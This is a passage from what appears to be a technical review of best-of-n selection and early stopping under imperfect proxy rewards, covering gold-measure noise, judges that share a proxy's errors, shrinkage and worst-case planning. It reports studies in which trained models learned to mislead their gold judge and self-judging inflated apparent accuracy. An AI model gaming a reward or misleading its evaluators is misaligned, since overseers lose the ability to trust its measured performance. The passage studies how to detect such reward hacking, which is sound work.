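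On half of the public collection, they calculated the statistic for the top four of 32 answers and, if it was negative, set a cap on n. They then tested the cap on the other half. The statistic predicted where a cap would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. This is evidence against the view that the tail always needs its own measurement. But a pool of 32 provides little evidence about errors that affect only the top one in 1,000, where a separate measurement should matter most.

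By the rule of three, if the chooser takes gold measurements of 30 candidates from the top 1/n and finds no gross errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the candidates there have one. For n = 64, they would score 1,920 candidates with the proxy and measure the top 30. A random sample would need 1,920 gold measurements to give the same assurance. As n grows, the chooser has to score more candidates with the proxy but doesn't need more gold measurements.

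In the running example, those 30 would include about six candidates whose scores overstate their true value by more than 5 points, so the check would almost certainly find the problem. Comparing two levels of the ranking would also show whether selection has gone too far. Candidates in the top 1/256 have an average true value of about 0.5, while those between the top 1/64 and the top 1/256 average about 1.7. About 13 gold labels from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though finding 13 in the top 1/256 means scoring about 3,300 candidates.

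For a language model, the chooser should rank answers within each prompt and spread the labels over many prompts. A clean result applies only to the part of the ranking that the chooser sampled and to the model that produced the candidates, so a developer who trains a model against the proxy would have to label new top-scoring answers as the model changes.

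## Whether the held-out measure can be trusted

Choosing the n at which the gold score peaks requires no model of the proxy's noise, but it depends heavily on the gold measure. That measure has errors too, and trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best means selecting on it. Critics can therefore object that early stopping only moves the problem from one proxy to another.

Choosing a setting by its gold score is a much weaker selection than best-of-1,024. Best-of-1,024 picks one of 1,024 candidates using a single score for each, while choosing a setting means picking one of perhaps a dozen, each averaged over many gold measurements. This makes the choice more reliable if the gold measure's errors are random noise, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the gold measure shares with the proxy.

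### Noise and flat peaks

Suppose the gold measure is exact and the chooser in the running example runs best-of-n once on each of 100 prompts. The winner's true value has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.1. The expected true values at 32, 64 and 128 candidates are about 1.31, 1.33 and 1.20, which are too close together to distinguish reliably with 100 prompts.

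Using the same candidates for every setting makes comparisons between settings less noisy. If best-of-64 uses the first 64 of the 128 candidates, both settings pick the same winner on half the prompts, and those prompts add no noise. The standard error of the difference falls from about 0.16 to about 0.11. The chooser would then need about 300 prompts to separate best-of-64 from best-of-128 by two standard errors, but at least several thousand to separate best-of-32 from best-of-64.

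Few choosers need that precision. A setting can beat the true best in the measurements only if the difference between their errors is at least as large as the true value lost by choosing it. Small errors can therefore cause only small losses, even if they move the measured peak a long way. Near the peak of the running example, the loss is about

0.15 × [log(n/50)]².

The best n is hard to locate because the peak is flat, but for the same reason its exact location matters little. An n that is off by a quarter loses only about 0.01, and twice the best n loses about 0.07.

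Using far too many candidates loses more true value than using far too few. Expected true value peaks near 64 candidates. It is still about 0.7 with best-of-4, which uses about a sixteenth as many, but falls to about 0.24 with best-of-1,024, which uses about 16 times as many.

### The one-standard-error rule

One way to allow for this asymmetry is the one-standard-error rule, which picks the weakest setting whose measured value is within one standard error of the best. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the rule to 1984 work on regression trees by Breiman and co-authors, where it favoured simpler trees.

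Suppose the measured values at 16, 32, 64 and 128 candidates are 1.15, 1.28, 1.25 and 1.32, with a standard error of 0.1. Choosing the highest value would mean using 128 candidates. The rule accepts any value above 1.22, which is one standard error below the highest, and picks the smallest number of candidates that qualifies. That is 32, which is better than 128 by about 0.11 in the running example.

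The width of one standard error is a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that a one-sided test at the 5% level would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors. Using the rule also requires a reason to prefer smaller or larger values. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) kept the best-scoring value of a smoothing parameter because there was no prior reason to prefer more or less smoothing. A smaller n is preferable for two reasons, because it requires fewer candidates and because it avoids the steep losses beyond the peak. If true value never falls, though, the rule gives up some of the gain, and the only benefit is generating fewer candidates.

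The rule can also be too cautious when all the settings share the same data. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) used it to decide how many resonances (peaks in a nuclear reaction rate) to fit to measurements. The original rule picked far too few, while a version that accounted for the correlation between the options' errors came close to the right number. For best-of-n, the appropriate standard error is that of the *difference* between two settings. Best-of-48 and best-of-64 on shared candidates pick the same winner three times in four, so their difference has a standard error of only about 0.07 with 100 prompts.

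### Noise during a training run

Noise is harder to handle during training, because the developer has to decide whether to stop before seeing the rest of the curve. Zhang and colleagues tested how noise affects EvalStop, which ends a job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score. They simulated jobs, some of whose scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after peaking, and added normally distributed noise to the scores.

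| Standard deviation of the noise | Declining jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped | Share of stopped jobs that were declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 2.9% | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 11.6% | 85.3% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% | 81.1% |

Zhang and colleagues consider noise of up to 0.05 realistic for language-model benchmarks. The rule worked fairly well in that range, and even at 0.12 it identified declining jobs better than the simpler rules did. But the healthy jobs in the simulation kept improving, which protected them from false alarms. If a job's true score stayed level, three readings in a row would be in falling order one time in six, and a series of six readings would contain such a run about half the time. Stopping a job that has levelled off does little harm unless it has only paused and would have improved later.

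The noise in the test was also independent from one evaluation to the next. Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms if the noise has heavy tails or is correlated between evaluations. They suggest thresholds that account for the uncertainty of each reading. A developer can also halve the noise by evaluating each checkpoint on four times as many prompts.

### Choosing and reporting on the same data

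Keeping the best of k noisy measurements overstates the value of the chosen setting, just as the optimizer's curse overstates the value of a chosen project. If the errors are normal with standard error SE, the largest of k errors averages at most

SE × √(2 ln k).

Doubling n from 1 to 4,096 gives 13 settings, so with a standard error of 0.1 the limit is about 0.23. In the running example, the inflation would be closer to 0.1, because only about four of the 13 settings are good enough to have a realistic chance of being chosen. Measuring the chosen setting again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its value, though it doesn't improve the choice.

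Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this inflation on public leaderboards, which rank AI systems by their average score on a fixed set of tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of m tasks, with replacement, from the benchmark's N tasks, where m is smaller than N.
2. Rank the systems on that sample, and record how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
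3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.
4. Multiply by √(m/N), because a score based on more tasks is less noisy.

They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which their snapshot had 173 entries. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. A single score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the formula above allows inflation of up to about 5.8 points. The estimate is much smaller because most entries were far behind the leaders and because all of them attempted the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raised every score.

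The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and was largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking systems on half of each benchmark and scoring the winners on the other half. The winners' scores dropped by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced that error to 0.73. The correction accounts only for luck in the sample of tasks, not for errors in judging or for developers tuning their systems to the benchmark. Someone tuning n could use the same procedure, with prompts in place of tasks and settings in place of systems.

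### Reusing a gold set many times

The limit SE × √(2 ln k) assumes that the developer listed the k settings in advance. A developer who keeps one set of gold-labelled prompts for months will look at results, think of new settings and test them on the same prompts. Twenty yes-or-no results can lead to about a million (2²⁰) different final settings. With k at a million, the limit rises from 0.23 to about 0.53.

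*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a reusable holdout for this situation. The developer may examine one set of data freely, while an algorithm called Thresholdout controls access to a second. When the developer asks for the average value of a setting, the algorithm compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the first set's average, which reveals almost nothing about the second set. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the second set's average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

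A developer can therefore ask a great many questions as long as few of their ideas fit only the data they have already seen. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of such ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the guarded set's size. For someone choosing n once from a short list, a fresh set of prompts is simpler.

Repeated looks also raise the risk of a false alarm when gold measurements arrive one at a time, because an ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will get a false alarm about 19% of the time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reviews tests that avoid this problem by using e-values. An e-value is the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

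Suppose the hypothesis is that best-of-64 beats best-of-128 at most half the time on prompts where their chosen answers differ in gold value. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes a fifth of their holdings on best-of-64 each time, so the holdings grow by 20% after a win and shrink by 20% after a loss. If the hypothesis is true, the holdings do not grow on average, and the chance that they ever reach c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sets out. The chooser can therefore check after every prompt and reject the hypothesis once the holdings reach 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true. If best-of-64 wins 60% of the time, reaching 20 takes about 150 comparisons.

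*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies betting tests of this kind to language models. The simple version here tests only how often one setting wins, so a rare disaster counts as a single loss. Someone worried about rare disasters would have to bet on the size of the difference instead.

### Judges that share the proxy's errors

Larger samples and careful tests deal with random error, but the gold measure is often another model with its own systematic errors. Suppose the gold score equals true value plus a fraction c of the proxy's error, plus noise unrelated to either. On average, the winner's gold score under best-of-n is then its true value plus c times its proxy error. In the running example, a small c is enough to hide the reversal.

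| Candidates (n) | True value | Measured value, c = 0.1 | Measured value, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1.17 | about 1.3 | about 1.5 |
| 32 | about 1.31 | about 1.6 | about 1.8 |
| 64 | about 1.33 | about 1.7 | about 2.0 |
| 128 | about 1.20 | about 1.7 | about 2.2 |
| 256 | about 0.89 | about 1.7 | about 2.5 |
| 1,024 | about 0.24 | about 1.7 | about 3.2 |

When a tenth of the error is shared, the measured curve levels off where it should fall. When more than about an eighth is shared, the curve rises at every step in the table, so anyone who trusted it would use all 1,024 candidates.

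Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in the gold judge would not hide the decline. But a bias toward long answers in both the proxy and the gold judge can hide it, because stronger selection produces more long answers.

Judges do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. Ten judges with that correlation provide as much information as

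10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than about five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. If a proxy and a gold judge had errors of similar size with a correlation of 0.21, c would also be about 0.21. That would hide the reversal in the running example, provided that the sharing extended to the largest errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

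*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When language models were trained against judges that gave a score directly, their gold scores fell as training went on, as usual. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring kept very high gold scores, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that these models had learned to mislead the gold judge as well. Answers of this kind also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found this essential to the high gold scores. For the same reason, a developer who uses one model both to train the proxy and to decide when to stop should expect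 the proxy and the stopping measure to share errors.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) checks a model's verdicts against the known answers to school maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers without showing its reasoning, judged them itself, and trained on its own verdicts. The share it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was actually correct stayed near 20%.

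Zhou then gave the answers to judges from two other model families, Llama and Gemma. Both accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before. A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. These rates imply that a developer using Gemma as the gold measure would have seen apparent accuracy rise from about 81% to about 93%, while one using the panel would have seen it rise from about 50% to about 57%. Either rise would have encouraged the developer to continue training that was achieving nothing. Zhou reports the same pattern for best-of-n without training, on programming and competition maths.

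The judge overstated accuracy much less when most answers were right, because it can do so only by accepting wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 84%, and the judge overstated it by only about nine points after training. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, where developers also have the most to gain from selection.

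### Making the gold measure more independent

Where answers can be checked, a hidden exact-match test avoids the problem. Zhou also found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. A judge that has committed independently can accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake.

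Models from the same family often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models by whether their answers matched a judge's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A gold judge should therefore be more accurate than the model it grades and come from a different family.

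For creative writing or advice, there may be no definite answer to commit to. The chooser can instead collect human labels for winners at a weak setting and a strong one, and compare the judge's average score with the human average at each. A constant gap is harmless, but if the gap grows, the judge shares some of the proxy's errors. If c is 0.2 in the running example, the gap grows from about 0.35 at 16 candidates to about 1.0 at 128, which 100 accurate human labels at each setting would easily reveal. Labels for ordinary answers would not be enough. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but they warn that this doesn't establish its reliability on stories written by an optimised model.

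### Applying a tuned setting to new cases

A one-time calibration like the one Khalaf and colleagues propose can go out of date when the prompts change. Suppose a chooser in the running example settles on 50 candidates when 1% of candidates are badly measured, and the share then rises to 4% on a new set of prompts. Best-of-50 now has an expected true value of about 0.8, while the best setting, near 17 candidates, would give about 1.0. If the share instead falls to 0.25%, best-of-50 gives about 1.5, while the best setting, near 170 candidates, would give about 1.65.

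A soft best-of-n temperature tuned for one type of scoring error could be the wrong choice for another. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) used soft best-of-n to choose among 75 candidates from a robot-control model. It compared four temperatures and ordinary best-of-75 on 60 cases, with ten repetitions of each. No single temperature gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of error in the scores.

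Changing the proxy can also change when a training run should stop. Raychev and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using different judges of equal size as the proxy. The gold judge compared the stories, and its verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points. With a trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the model peaked at 803 points but had fallen to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of that judge, the model never reached 803 but scored 542 at step 460. A developer who compared the two judges at that step would have picked the untrained one, even though the trained one gave much better results when training stopped at the right time. The gold judge was from the same model family as the proxies, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

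Random held-out prompts resemble the prompts used for tuning, so they cannot reveal whether the settings will fail on other kinds of prompts. A better test is to leave out a whole category, such as legal questions, tune on the rest and measure the loss on the omitted category. If the best settings differ widely between categories, the chooser can tune each category separately or use the weakest of those settings for all categories.

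During training, the developer can keep taking gold measurements instead of relying on one calibration. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) builds these measurements into the reward as audits and varies how often they happen, how severe the penalty is and which answers they target. It reports that frequent audits reduced gains in proxy reward that were not matched by gains in gold reward. Because the audits depend on the gold measure, they cannot correct an error that it shares with the proxy.

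## How each method fares when the noise model is wrong

A setting tuned for one share of badly measured candidates can be wrong for another, and the chooser rarely knows the share. In the running example, the best n for best-of-n is about 50 when the share is 1%, as before, and about 370 when it is 0.1% and everything else is unchanged, so a chooser who assumes the wrong one of these shares selects far too hard or far too gently.

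### A tenfold mistake about the share

The figures below come from direct calculation, like the others for this example. They assume a very large pool of candidates unless a row gives the number.

| Rule | True value if the share is 1% | True value if the share is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 (right for 1%) | about 1.33 | about 1.56 |
| Best of 370 (right for 0.1%) | about 0.7 | about 1.85 |
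| Random pick from the top 2% (right for 1%) | about 1.45 | about 1.69 |
| Random pick from the top 0.35% (right for 0.1%) | about 0.35 | about 1.94 |
| Highest posterior mean, assuming 1% | about 1.90 | about 2.12 |
| Highest posterior mean, assuming 0.1% | about 1.41 | about 2.36 |
| Highest posterior mean of 1,024, assuming purely normal error | about 0.24 | about 1.68 |

Under every method, assuming the share of gross errors is 0.1% when it is 1% leads to a larger loss than the reverse mistake. The two losses are more than 0.6 and about 0.3 for best-of-n, about 1.1 and 0.25 for the random pick, and about 0.5 and 0.25 for the posterior mean. The random pick loses the most when the share is underestimated because nearly every candidate in the top 0.35% is there through a gross error, whereas best-of-370 sometimes returns a candidate from further down.

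Shrinkage with the wrong share still does better than best-of-n with the right n. A chooser who assumes a share of 0.1% looks for a score near 5.1 instead of 4.3, which is only moderately too high. The mistake does bring back a mild reversal. With 1,024 candidates this chooser gets about 1.65, because few candidates score close to 5.1, but the value falls towards 1.41 as the pool grows.

Assuming purely normal error is far worse. The chooser goes back to ranking candidates by raw score and has no reason to stop. If the share is 0.1%, the damage appears only with more candidates, and the one chosen from a million is worth about 0.3. The tail rule gives the same advice as the normal model because the error is light-tailed at either share.

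Marking down unreliable candidates can fail in the same way. Suppose 1% of candidates are badly measured, and a chooser believes their test catches nine in ten of them. Discarding those would leave about 0.1%, so the chooser uses 370 candidates. If the test catches none, they get about 0.7.

Someone with a trustworthy gold measure doesn't have to assume a share. Going from 50 to 370 candidates lowers true value by more than 0.6 in one case and raises it by about 0.3 in the other. Using the gold measure on the best-of-50 and best-of-370 winners for 100 prompts would estimate this change with a standard error of about 0.15, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

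### Why selecting too hard usually costs more

Adding candidates increases the risk faster than the benefit. Going from 50 to 370 candidates raises the average value of an ordinary winner only from about 1.6 to about 2.1. If 1% of candidates are badly measured, it also raises the chance that the winner is one of them from about 17% to about 71%, and such a winner is worth little more than a random draw.

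The difference is larger when a gross error does active harm. Suppose that selecting a badly measured candidate also subtracts 5 points. The best n then falls to about 14 if the share of gross errors is 1%, and to about 110 if it is 0.1%. Using 14 when 110 was right loses about 0.4 points, while the opposite mistake loses about 1.25 and leaves the chooser worse off than picking at random.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar effect in a model of repeated attempts at a task with an imperfect checker. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. When the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was ten times the benefit of a right one, the best number was zero for almost all the language models considered.

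But selecting too hard does less harm than selecting too cautiously if the heavy tail is in the true values and the chooser thinks it is in the errors. Suppose that true value and error swap places in the running example, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The winner's true value is then its score minus its former true value. The best of 64 has a true value of about 3.6, and the best of 1,024 about 14.8. A chooser who attributes extreme scores to error and picks a candidate scoring near 4.3 gets about 2.4. Someone testing changes to a website, where a few ideas succeed enormously, could lose most of the available gain by being this cautious.

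*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* argues that best-of-n can keep improving even if the scores as a whole have a heavy tail, as long as right answers predominate among the highest scores.

### Errors in the assumed relation between noise and value

A chooser who knows exactly how reliable each score is can still shrink in the wrong direction. The usual empirical Bayes methods assume that a candidate's true value is unrelated to how precisely it was measured. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. True values have variance 1 within each group but average 0 in the first and 2 in the second, so over both groups they have mean 1 and variance 2. Errors have variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second.

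If a candidate from the first group scores 3 and one from the second scores 3.2, conventional shrinkage towards the overall mean gives about 2.33 and 1.73, so the first looks better. Shrinking each score towards its own group's mean gives 1.5 and 2.24, which correctly puts the second ahead. Selecting on raw scores would also have picked the second.

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) found this in real data when choosing neighbourhoods where children from poor families go on to do well. Where the independence assumption failed badly, conventional shrinkage selected neighbourhoods with less economic mobility, on average, than the raw estimates did. A version that let the prior depend on precision selected neighbourhoods with substantially more mobility. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), citing work by Mehta, describes a possible case in schools. If unusually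 good and unusually bad teachers get smaller classes, raw estimates can beat the ordinary posterior mean.

The choice of method often makes little difference. *Shrink Responsibly* gives an example in which school grades were ranked by their effect on pupils' progress to find the top and bottom quarters. Raw estimates put 43 grades in those two quarters, and switching to shrinkage replaced three of them with three others.

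Small errors in a fitted model also tend to cause little loss. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) shows that the value lost by selecting on estimated posterior means shrinks faster than the error in the estimates. A small error can only reverse the order of candidates with nearly equal posterior means, so choosing the wrong one loses little. In the running example with a 1% share, aiming for a score of 4.5 instead of 4.3 loses only about 0.03.

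That reassurance applies when the model has roughly the right form. Mudd and colleagues simulated several cases where it doesn't. As the true average effect moved away from the assumed prior mean, ordinary shrinkage got worse and uncorrected results got better. Ordinary shrinkage also got worse when experiments had to pass a test on two correlated measures but the analysis modelled only one. These simulations measured errors in the estimates, not in the choice of candidate. When errors are normal with equal variances, a wrong prior mean would not change which candidate wins.

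Methods that share a model of the wrong form can all fail together. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) compares planners, which decide what questions a system asks before it predicts a label. In one task, the answer to an opening question showed which of the remaining questions were worth asking. With a model that captured this structure, the best planner reached 95.9% accuracy. When a standard criterion was used to choose the model's size, the resulting model left the structure out, and every planner's accuracy fell to between 41% and 47%.

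### Averaging over noise models

A chooser who is unsure what share of candidates is badly measured can give each possible share a probability and work out the expected true value over all of them. For a single candidate, equal belief in 1% and 0.1% means a 0.55% chance that it is badly measured. The posterior mean then peaks near a score of 4.5, compared with about 4.3 for 1% and about 5.1 for 0.1%.

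The result is close to the cautious answer because the peak's position depends roughly on the logarithm of the share, and 0.55% is about three quarters of the way from 0.1% to 1% on a logarithmic scale. In a large pool, aiming for 4.5 gives a true value of about 1.88 if the share is 1%, which is within about 0.03 of the best possible, and about 2.21 if the share is 0.1%, which is within about 0.15.

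Averaging also removes the worst effect of assuming purely normal error. Suppose a chooser is 99% sure that all errors are normal and gives the running example a 1% chance. The average share is only 0.01%, but the posterior mean has a peak, near 5.85, and a score of 30 no longer looks attractive. This protection is weak, because if the share is really 1%, a candidate who scores 5.85 is worth only about 0.45.

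A chooser who can see the whole pool can do better by updating those probabilities before choosing. Among 1,024 candidates, an average of about 5.7 scores would fall above 6 or below −6 if the share is 1%, and about 0.6 if it is 0.1%. Guessing 1% when there are three or more such scores, and 0.1% otherwise, would be wrong about 8% of the time if the share is 1% and about 2% of the time if it is 0.1%. The method works because, under both noise models, the extreme scores come from error, so it could not reveal that they came from true value.

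For best-of-n, the chooser averages the two curves of true value against n, one for each possible share. If both shares are considered equally likely, the average peaks near 95 candidates, where the true value is about 1.28 if the share is 1% and about 1.70 if it is 0.1%.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to choose the setting with the best result under the least favourable noise model. In every row of the first table, the least favourable share is 1%, so someone using this approach acts as if that share were certain and draws 50 candidates, however likely they think it is.

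A variant chooses n to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how much worse the chooser does than with the right n. This gives about 120 candidates and a regret of at most about 0.11, whichever share is correct. It is less cautious than averaging here because drawing too few candidates when the share is 0.1% also counts as regret.

For two known shares, the answers of 50, 95 and 120 are close enough that the choice between these principles hardly matters. The choice matters more when the list of noise models is open-ended. If the chooser adds a share of 4%, which they consider very unlikely, the best worst-case n drops to about 17, while the average barely moves. If they allow errors of any size in either direction, Carey's result applies and only a blind draw from the reference model has any guarantee.

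Averaging is easier to defend when the chooser makes many similar decisions, the losses add up, and past cases give some basis for the probabilities. A company choosing thousands of answers a day can accept some poor ones in return for a better average. Worst-case planning makes more sense when the chooser faces a single irreversible decision or when the probabilities would be pure guesses.

It is also more suitable when the optimiser can move towards the errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' behaviour, points out that training against a checker moves the robot's behaviour towards cases the checker gets wrong. A correction that held before a round of training stops holding afterwards. Probabilities based on earlier errors would then be too optimistic.

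A chooser with some gold measurements can combine the two approaches. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes two rules for choosing n from a list. The first takes the n with the highest estimated true value. The second takes the n whose improvement over a single draw has the highest lower confidence bound, and falls back to n = 1 if no bound is above zero. Suppose the estimated improvement is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.1 at n = 8, and 0.40 with a standard error of 0.3 at n = 64. The first rule picks 64. The second picks 8, because the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.14 at n = 8 and −0.09 at n = 64. The second rule's guarantee covers sampling noise in the gold measurements, but not errors that the gold measure shares with the proxy.

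### Errors on common and rare outputs

Averaging and worst-case planning can lead to very different choices when the chooser doesn't know which outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs and two proxies. The example uses no language model, so its results are exact.

| Output | Share of the reference model | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
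|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. A random draw has a true reward of about 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises this to about 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it towards 0.10 as it selects output e more often. With 87 or more candidates, the result is worse than a random draw. Under proxy B, every extra candidate lowers the true reward, which is about 0.18 with two candidates and about 0.003 with eight.

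Someone who tuned n for proxy A would therefore lose almost all the reward under proxy B. If they thought the two proxies equally likely, n = 7 would maximise their expected reward at about 0.34, but with an even chance of getting almost nothing. A single draw has the best worst case, with a reward of 0.31 under either proxy.

Proxy B's mistake is easier to detect than proxy A's. Under the reference model, proxy A has a correlation of about 0.93 with true reward, while proxy B's is about −0.43. Among 20 outputs drawn at random, about ten would be output a, so gold measurements would reveal proxy B's error immediately. But there is about a 44% chance that the same 20 include neither of the outputs that proxy A overrates. An error on common outputs therefore does harm sooner but is easy to find, while an error on rare outputs can pass an ordinary check and do harm only under strong selection.

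Limiting how far a method can move from the reference model helps with the error in proxy A but not the one in proxy B. Wahi also considers a restricted way of reweighting the outputs, as a simple stand-in for changing a model's instructions. At its highest setting, this method reaches a true reward of about 0.60 under proxy A, because it can't concentrate entirely on output e. Under proxy B, the true reward falls to about 0.04, because the overrated output was already common.

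A limit on KL divergence does give some protection wherever the errors lie, provided they are bounded. If all errors fall within a range of width w, moving d nats from the reference model can increase the average error by at most

w × √(d/2).

For best-of-8 under proxy B, w is 0.95 and d is about 0.67, so the bound on how much further the proxy overrates the selected outputs is about 0.55. The actual increase is about 0.45. The bound doesn't ensure that true reward goes up.

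The smaller of two moves is also not always the safer one. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy scores one of them 1 and the others 0. Moving about 0.28 nats towards one of the correctly scored outputs lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving only 0.013 nats towards the overrated output raises it to 0.40.

### A test with three kinds of error

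A literature search found no experiment that compared all these methods under the same wrong noise model. In one of the closest, Khalaf and colleagues varied the share of top answers that their proxy got wrong, but they retuned the selection each time using the true reward, so they did not test the effect of misjudging that share. Another, *Best-of-Tails*, compared several selection rules across real reward models, but did not deliberately give any of them a wrong noise model.

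The closest direct test is the robot-control study mentioned earlier. Khattar, Liu and colleagues ran the control model in simulation on 60 tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted what each would do over five steps and scored it for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues then put one of three errors into this simulator:

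- random noise of 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects;
- an arm that responded too weakly to commands;
- an arm that responded too strongly.

The experiment compared best-of-75 with soft best-of-75 at four values of β. β is an inverse temperature, so a higher β means harder selection. For each kind of error, the table gives the share of attempts that finished the task safely, then the share with any safety violation.

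| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | A good soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (β = 2) |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (β = 16) |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (β = 8) |

Without selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. Moderate softness helped with both arm errors, but the softest setting, β = 0.5, lost most of the gain. No single β was best on both measures for every error.

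The evidence for soft selection is suggestive but not strong. Each completion rate comes from 600 attempts, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of almost three percentage points. The good settings were also picked by comparing several on the same attempts, which biases their results upward. Surprisingly, soft selection with the weak-arm error safely finished more tasks than the 49.8% that best-of-75 finished with an error-free simulator. This could be chance, but even the error-free simulator looks only five steps ahead, so its score is also a proxy for finishing the task.

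Even the "moderate" settings here select hard. Khattar and colleagues divide the scores by their typical spread within a pool before applying β. At β = 8, a candidate scoring one spread above another is about 3,000 times as likely to win, while one scoring a tenth of a spread above is about twice as likely. At these settings, the choice is therefore random mainly among candidates with nearly equal top scores.

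Rescaling matters if the chooser misjudges the kind of error. Position noise made the scores vary about 4.5 times as much as the weak-arm error did. Someone who tuned a raw temperature for the weak arm and then encountered position noise would select at a β of about 72, when the best setting tried was 2. Dividing the scores by their spread prevents the larger spread from inflating β and requires no gold measurements, but it doesn't correct for the lower β that position noise requires.

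Filtering out candidates that the simulator marked as unsafe did not solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions under position noise with such a filter, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, more dangerous movements looked safe and scored well, and the filter could not remove them because it relied on the same faulty predictions.

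They also tried fitting the relative weights of the safety and progress scores to each kind of error. With the over-responsive arm, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50 on one group of tasks, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% over the 57 tasks left out of the fitting. With the weak arm, the fitted weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The weights for the arm errors came from only 90 decisions in three tasks, which may have been too few to separate the effect of the error from the peculiarities of those tasks. The fitted rule also selected less sharply than the one it replaced, so the new weights may not be the only cause of these changes.
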